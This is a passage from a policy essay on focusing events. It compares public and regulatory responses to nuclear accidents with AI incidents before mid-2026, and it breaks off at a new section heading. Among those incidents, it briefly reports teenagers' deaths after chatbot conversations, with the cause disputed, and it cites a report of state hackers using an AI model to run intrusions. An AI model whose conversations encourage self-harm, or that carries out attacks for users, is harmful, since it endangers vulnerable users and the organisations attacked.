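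The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that about two million people received an average dose of 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 from a year of natural radiation in the area. Someone standing at the edge of the site throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. Regulators usually assume, as a precaution, that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with about a 5 percent chance of a fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem. On that assumption, the accident would eventually cause about one death among the two million people, too few for any study to detect. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also concluded that the physical effects were negligible, though the epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed Columbia's data in 1997 and argued that cancers had increased downwind.

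Public attention to Three Mile Island depended on what people thought might happen next. On the first day, Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, played down the danger, and Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he said the situation was more complex. On Friday the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and around 140,000 people left the area. On Saturday word spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. By Sunday engineers had worked out that it could not, because the vessel held no free oxygen. By chance, *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown and a cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

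Three Mile Island had some of the features that later kept Deepwater Horizon in the news. There was a new development every day and no clear end, but there was no visible harm like the spill's oiled birds. The harm was a possibility, and contradictory official statements made it harder to dismiss. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found most of the reporting balanced and attributed much of the confusion to officials and company staff who were confused themselves.

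In 1976, about 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that reactors should cut back operations until stricter safety rules were in force. That share rose to about two-thirds in April 1979, after the accident, then fell to a little over half by the following January. Trust in the regulator suffered too. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident whose author grew up in a town about twenty miles from the plant, reports that people there did not think highly of the NRC afterwards.

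### The Kemeny Commission, the NRC and INPO

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission in April 1979 under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported at the end of October. Its members found some faulty equipment, as they had expected, but they laid most of the blame on the people and organisations that ran and regulated the industry.

The most damaging evidence came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so nothing melted. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had built both reactors, wrote memos warning that it could happen again elsewhere. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse accident had clearly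 revealed the possibility of future harm, but only specialists heard of it, and they did not act on what they knew.

The commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power. The commission did not call for a halt to new reactors. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought it had been far too careful. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he complained that it avoided clear answers, and he cited as evidence the praise its report received from both parties in Congress and the industry's relief.

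The regulatory changes were nonetheless extensive. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until early 1980 and then issued a long list of new requirements. Companies had to retrain operators, improve control-room instruments and tell the NRC immediately about significant events. They also had to rehearse emergency plans with state and local officials. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other event in history.

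This is much better evidence of event-related learning than most disasters offer. Investigators had found that operators misread the plant and that nobody was ready to evacuate the area, and the new rules dealt with training, instruments and evacuation. But some of the changes that the NRC lists as made "since the accident" had started earlier. The programme that places inspectors at each plant dates from 1977, and after the accident the NRC expanded it to at least two inspectors per plant. Stricter fire protection, also on the list, goes back to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The agency also has a reason to describe the accident as the moment it became a better regulator.

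In December 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sets standards for running a plant and inspects each one with teams staffed partly from other companies' plants. It then shows executives how their plants compare with the rest. It has no legal power to punish anyone and relies on embarrassment among peers. The companies had a strong motive to submit because Three Mile Island had shown that one badly run plant could discredit them all.

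INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential. Managers may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders cannot check what the inspectors found. In Birkland's terms, INPO was a form of both learning and containment, since it improved safety while keeping the details within the policy community.

### Why Congress did less

Most of these changes came from the NRC and from the companies. Congress held many hearings but passed little new legislation. Birkland contrasts this with the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

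When an accident's harm is intangible, photographs cannot settle the dispute over it, and each side can interpret the event as it likes. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power could say that a reactor had melted after the industry had promised it would not. Supporters could answer that the containment building had kept nearly all the radiation in.

Polarisation also weakened the accident's effect. Drawing more people into a dispute usually helps the side that wants change, but much of the public had already joined the fight over nuclear power by 1979. Opponents had spent years challenging reactors at licensing hearings, in court and in state referendums. In 1977 Congress had abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which a few mostly pro-nuclear members had controlled nuclear policy since the 1940s. The accident therefore brought in fewer new participants than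 the oil spill did, and both sides already had experts to dismiss it or stress its importance.

The House voted down a six-month moratorium on construction permits in November 1979, and in 1980 Congress passed more modest measures on emergency planning and safety research. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident had a larger effect, changing the focus of federal legislation and regulatory standards between 1979 and 1985 and encouraging increasingly strict safety rules. Much of the difference comes from counting the NRC's rules together with acts of Congress, since the NRC made most of the reforms. It already had the legal authority to impose new requirements, so it did not need a majority in Congress to act.

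With only one American accident to go on, we cannot tell how much of Congress's weak response was due to the harm being intangible and how much to polarisation. A reactor accident that visibly killed people might have overcome the polarisation. There was also no nuclear equivalent of the oil-spill bill.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

The anti-nuclear movement was older than the Three Mile Island accident, although the writer Mark Lynas claimed in the *Los Angeles Times* that the accident gave birth to a movement that stopped dozens of half-built or proposed plants. Many people believe more broadly that the accident stopped the United States from building reactors. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, tested that belief against the dates on which American companies ordered, started, finished and cancelled reactors.

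The last order for a US reactor came in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Companies were already ordering few reactors by then, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that about 40 percent of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before 1979. It adds that the industry likewise faced economic obstacles worldwide before Fukushima.

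Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the decline. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 percent a year from the late 1970s. Demand doubles in ten years at the first rate and rises by about a third at the second. A company that in 1970 had planned to double its capacity over the decade would have needed only about a third of the new plants. Companies aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the busiest time, but as growth slowed, the national figure reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed at 30 percent or more through 1984.

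The nuclear industry had several other problems at about the same time. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Builders had started some reactors with as little as 10 percent of the design complete and had to keep changing them. A 1978 law also let independent producers compete to sell power, so investors had to bear more of the risk of an expensive reactor. In France, West Germany and Britain, costs rose and schedules slipped without an accident like Three Mile Island.

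The 40 percent figure shows that companies had other reasons to cancel reactors, but not why they cancelled the remaining 60 percent. The dates of the orders are stronger evidence, because the accident cannot explain why orders dried up before it happened. The accident could still have kept orders from resuming when interest rates fell, and a count of past orders cannot rule that out.

The Three Mile Island accident probably delayed plants that were already under construction. The shortest building times were about five years for reactors started between 1966 and 1972, rose for those started in 1973, peaked for those started in 1974 and then fell. Koomey and Hultman suggest that by 1979 the 1973 and 1974 plants were far enough along that new rules meant expensive changes to finished work. They call this only suggestive, because companies with too much capacity had their own reasons to build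 slowly.

They conclude that the other causes combined mattered more to new orders than Three Mile Island did. But one of those causes is the industry's loss of public credibility, and they call the accident a pivotal event in that loss, so their comparison counts part of the accident's effect among the other causes. The basic result does not depend on this, because orders had stopped before the greatest damage to the industry's credibility.

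American companies kept building reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They finished plants they had already started, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 that year to 112 in 1990. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* groups Three Mile Island with Chernobyl and Fukushima as accidents that disrupted the industry's growth, but notes that Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee began operating in 2016, 43 years after construction started. The undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, supplied more than 800,000 homes. It closed in September 2019 with fifteen years left on its licence, when cheap natural gas was driving many American reactors out of business.

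### Chernobyl: a secret that crossed borders

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. The operators had disabled several safety systems and let the reactor fall to very low power, at which this design was unstable. When they pressed the shutdown button, a design flaw made the control rods briefly increase the reaction. The reactor blew apart, and it had no containment building like the one that had held in the radiation at Three Mile Island. The fire lasted about ten days.

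Two workers died that night, and 28 firefighters and plant staff died of radiation sickness within months. Several thousand people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many from drinking contaminated milk. Most survived because the disease is usually treatable. A group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die of cancers caused by the accident. Estimates for all of Europe are much higher because they apply a very small risk to hundreds of millions of people. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986, and about 210,000 more resettled later.

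The Soviet government said nothing to the outside world about Chernobyl for two days. On April 28 an alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, where workers found radioactive material that had not come from their reactor. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a few sentences confirming an accident. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about it publicly until May 14. In the meantime Western reporters had almost no information, and the American news agency United Press International carried a false report of 2,000 dead.

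Chernobyl therefore fails Birkland's condition of simultaneous knowledge. But the fallout revealed the accident, and the delay in reporting it became a second scandal. No general treaty required a country to warn its neighbours about a reactor accident, so the Soviet Union had broken none by keeping quiet, and the obvious remedy was to create one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations with members on both sides of the Cold War, drew up two conventions to fill the gap. Experts negotiated the texts in Vienna in July and August. Soviet scientists gave foreign colleagues an unexpectedly frank account of the accident in late August, and the IAEA's members adopted both conventions on September 26, five months after the explosion. The first, on early notification, came into force a month later and requires a country to report an accident if the radioactive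 release could affect another country's safety. The second, on assistance, sets out how a country can ask for help and how others should respond.

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, cites these as binding agreements that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, and thinks they succeeded partly because the IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate. The negotiators could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Congress was later in a similar position when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

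Governments could also sign the conventions without giving up much. Neither convention obliges a government to close or redesign a reactor or to accept an inspection, and neither covers compensation. The assistance convention lets a country decline to help, and the notification convention makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on a nuclear safety treaty. They did not want foreigners deciding whether their reactors were safe enough, and serious work began only in the early 1990s, when the Soviet bloc had collapsed and Western countries were worried about the reactors it had left behind. The Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted in June 1994 and came into force in October 1996. It commits members to general principles and requires them to submit regular reports for other members to criticise, but it has no penalties. Nuclear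 companies moved somewhat faster, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It largely copied its system of peer inspections from INPO, which American companies had set up after Three Mile Island.

National policies diverged after Chernobyl, as they would again in 2011. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. France kept building. In West Germany, parents worried for months about contaminated sandpits and milk. The Social Democrats, who had supported reactors when in government, voted in August 1986 to abandon them within ten years. That commitment mattered later, but the party was in opposition at the time, so no reactors closed as a result.

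### Fukushima: the tsunami and the reactors

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and diesel generators took over when the earthquake cut the power supply. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of under 6 metres. The water knocked out most of the generators. Without power for cooling, the cores of three reactors melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the reactor buildings. Television showed the explosions live or soon afterwards.

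The tsunami and the reactor accident struck the same region on the same day, which allows a comparison of how people far away responded to each. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people. Nobody died of radiation sickness, though the Japanese government has accepted that radiation exposure caused one worker's later death from lung cancer. The United Nations committee that studies radiation has found no health effects among residents that it can attribute directly to radiation. Yet the reactor accident, not the tsunami, led foreign governments to order safety reviews and parliaments in Europe to rewrite their energy laws. The number of victims did not determine which part of the disaster changed policy abroad. This was partly reasonable, because Germany had reactors but did not face tsunamis like Japan's.

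The response to the Fukushima accident killed people. Around 160,000 people left their homes, and the prefecture's authorities have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the upheaval, mainly among old people who lost medical care or had to move several times. These deaths were spread out over time and got much less attention abroad than the explosions did.

American news outlets moved on from Fukushima within about two weeks, after Western forces began bombing Libya on March 19. Opinion outside Japan often settled just as quickly. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power in the first week of March 2011, days before the earthquake, and the same share favoured it a year later. In Britain, Ipsos MORI found that support fell after the accident but had recovered by the end of the year. In Japan the change lasted, and for years most people told pollsters that they wanted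 to reduce nuclear power or give it up.

Fukushima produced no new treaty. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience than at the time of Chernobyl, but in September 2011 its members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety improvements at existing plants. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. An established institution was therefore not enough to produce binding rules. Chernobyl had exposed a simple gap, the lack of a duty to warn other countries, but the proposals that remained after Fukushima would have cost owners of old reactors a lot of money.

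### One accident and several national policies

Governments had broadly the same information about Fukushima, and most of their countries received very little of its fallout. Their policies before and after the accident were as follows.

| Country | Policy before March 2011 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Had just extended the lives of its 17 reactors | Shut eight in 2011 and set 2022 as the end date for the rest |
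| Switzerland | Considering replacements for its old reactors | Decided to build no more, which voters approved in 2017 |
| Italy | No reactors, but the government planned to build some | Voters rejected the plan in June 2011 |
| France | About three-quarters of its electricity from reactors | Kept them and required extra emergency equipment |
| Britain | Planning new reactors | Reviewed safety and went ahead |
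| United States | 104 reactors and a few planned | Ordered backup equipment and licensed four new reactors in 2012 |
| China | Building more reactors than any other country | Paused approvals in March 2011 and resumed them in 2012 |

Germany changed its policy most dramatically. Chancellor Angela Merkel, a physicist who had supported nuclear power, suspended the extension of reactor lives three days after the earthquake and had the oldest reactors shut down. She said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. A state election in Baden-Württemberg was less than two weeks away, and after 58 years in power there, her party lost control of the state to a coalition led by the Greens. Parliament passed the new law by a large majority on June 30.

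Britain received the same news as Germany and is about as far from Japan. But all its main parties except the Liberal Democrats had supported new reactors, largely to reduce carbon emissions, and the Liberal Democrats had agreed as part of a coalition government not to block them. The chief nuclear inspector reported that British plants did not face the same hazards and that he saw no reason to curtail their operation. In Germany, opponents of nuclear power had a party in parliament, decades of experience, a public that remembered Chernobyl, and a ready proposal that had previously been law.

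In 2002 Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law under which the last reactor would probably have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, although many Germans opposed the extension. The Fukushima accident happened less than six months later. It brought the end of German nuclear power forward by more than a decade compared with the 2010 law. It also closed several reactors earlier than the 2002 law would have, but hardly changed the final date expected under that law. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

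Japan, where the harm was greatest, ended up between the two. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. In September 2012 Japan replaced the old regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a more independent one. By then every reactor had gone offline at least once, and the government aimed to phase out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. It lost the election that December, and its successor dropped the goal. Companies began restarting reactors in 2015 under the new regulator's stricter rules, but most of the 54 that Japan had before the accident have never run again.

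## AI harms before mid-2026 and why they did not anchor concern about catastrophe

No AI system before mid-2026 had caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But Birkland's definition of a focusing event sets no minimum number of victims, and at least one much smaller AI incident met all five of his conditions. Still, AI had no anchor for catastrophic risk, meaning an event that people regularly cite as proof of the danger, as opponents of nuclear power cited Three Mile Island.

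The six incidents below are all well known, so they are a biased sample of AI harms. The bias is useful here because if the incidents that drew the most attention did not anchor concern about catastrophe, obscure ones are unlikely to have done so.

### Six candidates

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The board concluded that the probable cause was the test operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised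 Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight.

Police released the dashboard video within days of the crash. Uber stopped testing everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Federal law did not change. The House had passed a bill in 2017 to let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road, but a similar Senate bill, the AV START Act, failed. The crash may have made the Senate bill harder to pass, but senators had already blocked a vote in January 2018, two months before the crash, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. The law firm Baker Donelson attributes the delay to disputes over cybersecurity, privacy and arbitration, while the magazine Reason blamed the bill's failure on "hyperactive safety fears."

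The bill would also have made companies explain to the government why their cars were safe. Such reports were voluntary, and Uber had not filed one, according to the NZ Herald. The NTSB later recommended making them mandatory (FreightWaves). In 2021 the federal road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes. But in February 2026 the head of the industry's trade association was still asking Congress for a comprehensive federal framework (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026).

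The second crash involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise told reporters about the collision but left out the dragging. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the grounds that the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

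In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud over more than a decade, and many had to repay sums that ruined them. From 2013, a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk helped select which applications officials checked. In 2017, a legal adviser at the tax authority warned in a memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents, but parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The country then set up a public register of government algorithms and gave its data-protection authority a unit to oversee them. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was already preparing when the government resigned, classes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

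In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates over the summer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces how parents organised, police investigated and legislators took up the issue. In spring 2025 New Jersey passed a criminal law on deceptive deepfakes, and Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. Westfield was one of several school cases behind these laws.

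Deaths linked to chatbots reached the public mainly through lawsuits. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with an invented persona on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied causing his death. That September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected young users, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. In October California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

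The last candidate came closest to the scenarios people fear from advanced AI. On November 13, 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little evidence for others to check its account. A House committee held a hearing in December, but Congress passed no law in response that year. Also in December, President Trump signed an order meant to discourage states from regulating AI.

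| Incident | Sudden | Rare | Harmful or revealing harm | Concentrated | Known to all at once | Policy area that responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber death, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vehicle testing |
| Dutch benefits scandal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, one group of parents | No, officials knew first | Discrimination and government algorithms |
| Cruise injury, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, Cruise knew of the dragging first | Robotaxi permits |
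| Westfield deepfakes, 2023 | Partly | Yes, at the time | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Sexual images |
| Chatbot-linked deaths, 2024–2025 | Each death, but not the pattern | Doubtful | Yes, with the cause disputed | Yes, mainly teenage users | No, lawsuits came months later | Child safety |
| AI-run espionage, 2025 | No, Anthropic chose when to announce it | Yes | Partly | Partly, few victims named | No, Anthropic had known since September | Cybersecurity, with a hearing only |

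The Tempe crash fits the definition of a focusing event as well as the *Exxon Valdez* spill does. The espionage campaign fits it worst, although it was the most relevant to catastrophic risk. The incidents that were easiest to notice were therefore about other harms. Five of the six incidents led to new rules or enforcement, in each case aimed at the particular harm involved.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued that high-profile incidents were driving AI policy. They cite the pushback against a British algorithm for sorting visa applicants, a law on AI in video job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. They don't say which incidents led to the two laws, so the visa case is their best evidence. All three examples concern discrimination, transparency or surveillance, which matches the pattern in the table.

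### The events American officials cited

Federal officials writing about AI before 2021 hardly mentioned accidents. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and selected for its AI website, including strategies, technical reports and statements of ethical principles. He coded about 2,300 pages paragraph by paragraph, recording among other things which events the writers mentioned.

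Schiff sorted the events into two groups. "Traditional" events included advances in performance, victories at games, military and geopolitical developments, and adoption by industry. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 percent of the 274 mentions were of traditional events, which leaves roughly a dozen for protests, scandals and disasters. Self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests and biased hiring software had all been in the news, but the documents mentioned few of them.

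In one typical passage, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited AI's progress at chess and Go. Schiff used a looser definition of an event than Birkland's, to capture whatever officials treated as one, and most of the events in these documents would not meet Birkland's definition.

Warnings from famous people had little effect on the documents either. Schiff found the concerns of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk "hardly present". He left artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) out of his detailed analysis of policy problems because it had fewer than 63 mentions, compared with 4,689 for the sixteen problems he kept.

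This is good evidence about the government's AI strategy, but weaker evidence about policy as a whole. An agency writing a research plan has little reason to discuss a car crash, while the NTSB wrote a long report on the one in Tempe. Schiff did all the coding himself, and his study ends in 2020 and leaves out congressional hearings, where disasters usually come up. Still, these were the documents in which officials discussed AI as a single subject, so an accident that changed how they thought about AI in general should have left some trace in them.

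Public pressure does not seem to have made up for this. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Public attention to AI tended to rise before congressional attention did. But this held only for AI in general and for its economic side. Public discussion of AI's ethical and social effects did not predict what Congress would discuss. About 5 percent of the public tweets concerned ethics, compared with 28 percent of those from Congress. Schiff warns that such timing is only weak evidence of cause, but the findings do suggest that before ChatGPT no large public movement was trying to turn AI scandals into a demand for general rules.

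### How incident databases select what they record

Researchers who want a longer list of candidates usually turn to incident databases, whose editors collect mostly news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly submit articles they happen to read. Human editors then decide whether each article describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI. At the time of the paper, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

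The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It uses a language model to sort clusters of news articles. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. It groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count an incident again when newspapers return to it months later. The gap between 1,460 and 9,218 therefore comes largely from differences in method.

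An incident must pass six filters to enter either database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States to get through easily, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't.

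The entries are skewed towards harms that get reported. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 percent of incidents in another database, AIAAIC, came from the United States, and that Tesla and Facebook were the most common deployers in the AIID. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on news coverage favour large companies in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. Every case in that study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

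Self-driving cars allow a direct check on the AIID, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AIID's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025 and finds a correlation of only 0.123. It also uses each series to classify months by how serious the problem seemed. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the AIID series included Teslas and some crashes outside California. Even so, the AIID counts gave almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling.

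Counts can also rise because public interest in AI brings in more reports, although reporters lose interest in failures that have become routine, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out. The totals are also unstable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from a few 2025 entries that described broad patterns, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

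The databases do not measure attention well either. Richards and colleagues found between one and 58 news reports attached to each AIID incident, but one prolific contributor told them about stopping when further articles contained nothing new or when time ran out. The databases are good evidence that AI had done many kinds of harm before 2026, but not of how often it did so or how much the public noticed.

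### Why none of them became an anchor

AI harms often build up slowly or fall on people who do not know each other, which makes them hard to turn into news. This explains many of the gaps in the databases, but not why the Tempe crash failed to become an anchor, since the crash took seconds and killed an identifiable person. The Dutch scandal, the slowest of the six, had the greatest political effect. A government fell after journalists and a parliamentary inquiry collected years of separate injustices into one story. Slow harm can therefore draw public attention, but connecting the individual cases takes a lot of work.

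Another obstacle is the long argument needed to connect an AI incident to a catastrophe. This matters more than the fact that the catastrophe lies in the future. Three Mile Island alarmed the country without any immediate deaths because people feared that the same reactor would do something worse within days. A worse version of the Tempe crash would kill more people, but that is very different from humans losing control of advanced AI. To connect the two, someone has to argue that they share an underlying weakness, and Stix and Maas note that specialists disagree about this. Some regard failures in present systems as small demonstrations of later problems, while others think nobody can extrapolate that far. The espionage campaign needed a shorter argument, but few people outside the field heard it.

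The causes were also in dispute, and each time people could point to something more familiar than AI. In Tempe, the operator had been looking at her phone. In San Francisco, another driver had hit the woman first, and in the Netherlands, harsh benefit laws caused much of the harm. OpenAI could point to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic to foreign spies. Such disputes make it easier to treat an incident as a problem with a particular person or company, but they do not prevent regulation. California legislated on chatbots while the courts were still considering what had caused the deaths, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a major law although many people blamed the captain.

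Knowing whom to blame may not help much either. Richards and colleagues looked at the 48 AIID incidents with reports that the editors had tagged as responses. Of these, 29 percent had no known developer or deployer, about three times the share in the whole database, and most of those were deepfakes. Most of the tagged reports recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, and only about 3 percent were official replies from the companies responsible. The sample is small and the tagging was inconsistent, so this is a hint at most. If the pattern is real, one possible reason is that victims with no company to sue turn to legislators.

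Companies usually know about an AI failure before the public does, which helps them contain it. But secrecy can make an incident bigger if people find out about it, as they did after Chernobyl. Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it had failed to show regulators. Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed the espionage campaign itself, choosing the date and supplying nearly all the facts, including that it had banned the accounts involved. Reporters therefore had no cover-up to expose. New reporting laws may not do much to reduce companies' control over what the public learns. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California's law on the largest AI developers nor New York's, which is due to take effect in 2027, requires public disclosure of the incidents companies report.

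A lack of pictures is a weaker explanation. The public could watch the dashboard video from Tempe, but it did not become a symbol of dangerous AI in general. In Westfield the police recovered none of the fake images, but the case still attracted reporters from Britain. Frightened families there were willing to speak, as families were after the chatbot deaths. Pictures probably help an incident get into the news, but they do not determine which wider problem people connect it to.

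The explanation that best fits all six cases is that people already saw each as another kind of problem. Tempe and San Francisco were about road safety, the Dutch case about discrimination, Westfield about sexual abuse, the teenagers' deaths about child safety, and the hacking about espionage. Each case therefore drew in agencies, lawyers and campaigners who knew the subject and had remedies to propose. The NTSB began its Senate testimony about Tempe by saying that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018 and that most such deaths were due to human error. That is a sensible way to open a discussion of road safety, but it makes a single death caused partly by software look like a small part of an old problem.

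Similarly, Schiff found that broad statements about AI ethics became narrower when individual government agencies applied them, because each agency interpreted them in terms of its existing job. A vehicle regulator can deal with unsafe cars but has no authority over AI as a whole. Before 2023, the United States had no agency that could have treated the Tempe crash as evidence about AI in general.

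Few outsiders were ready to connect these harms to catastrophe either. Stix and Maas describe a loose division between researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with long-term danger, though they think the differences are exaggerated. The people who knew most about cases like the Dutch scandal were mostly concerned with present harms, and many of them saw talk of catastrophe as a distraction. Catastrophic AI risk, unlike hurricane prevention, had organised advocates, but until about 2025 they seldom based their case on the incidents in the table.

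The chatbot lawsuits began to bring the two concerns together. The Raine family accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests to release a model ahead of Google, and people who fear catastrophe also worry about companies cutting corners in a race. But the rules that followed dealt with children and self-harm. Labeling alone doesn't explain the response to the espionage campaign either, because Anthropic presented it from the start as a warning about AI. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for urgent regulation, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played. When a company reports a danger from technology it sells, people also question its motives.

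Legislators acted on catastrophic AI risk before mid-2026, though no particular disaster had prompted them. California's law on the largest developers, signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic harm and loss of control, and New York's legislature had passed a similar bill that June. Both came before Anthropic's report.

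## ChatGPT as a focusing event without a disaster

The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on November 30, 2022. It was built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A million people signed up within five days. The launch hurt nobody, yet eleven months later 28 countries sent representatives to a summit in England on the most serious risks from AI. No AI accident or scandal before mid-2026 led to anything like that summit.

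### The launch and the five conditions

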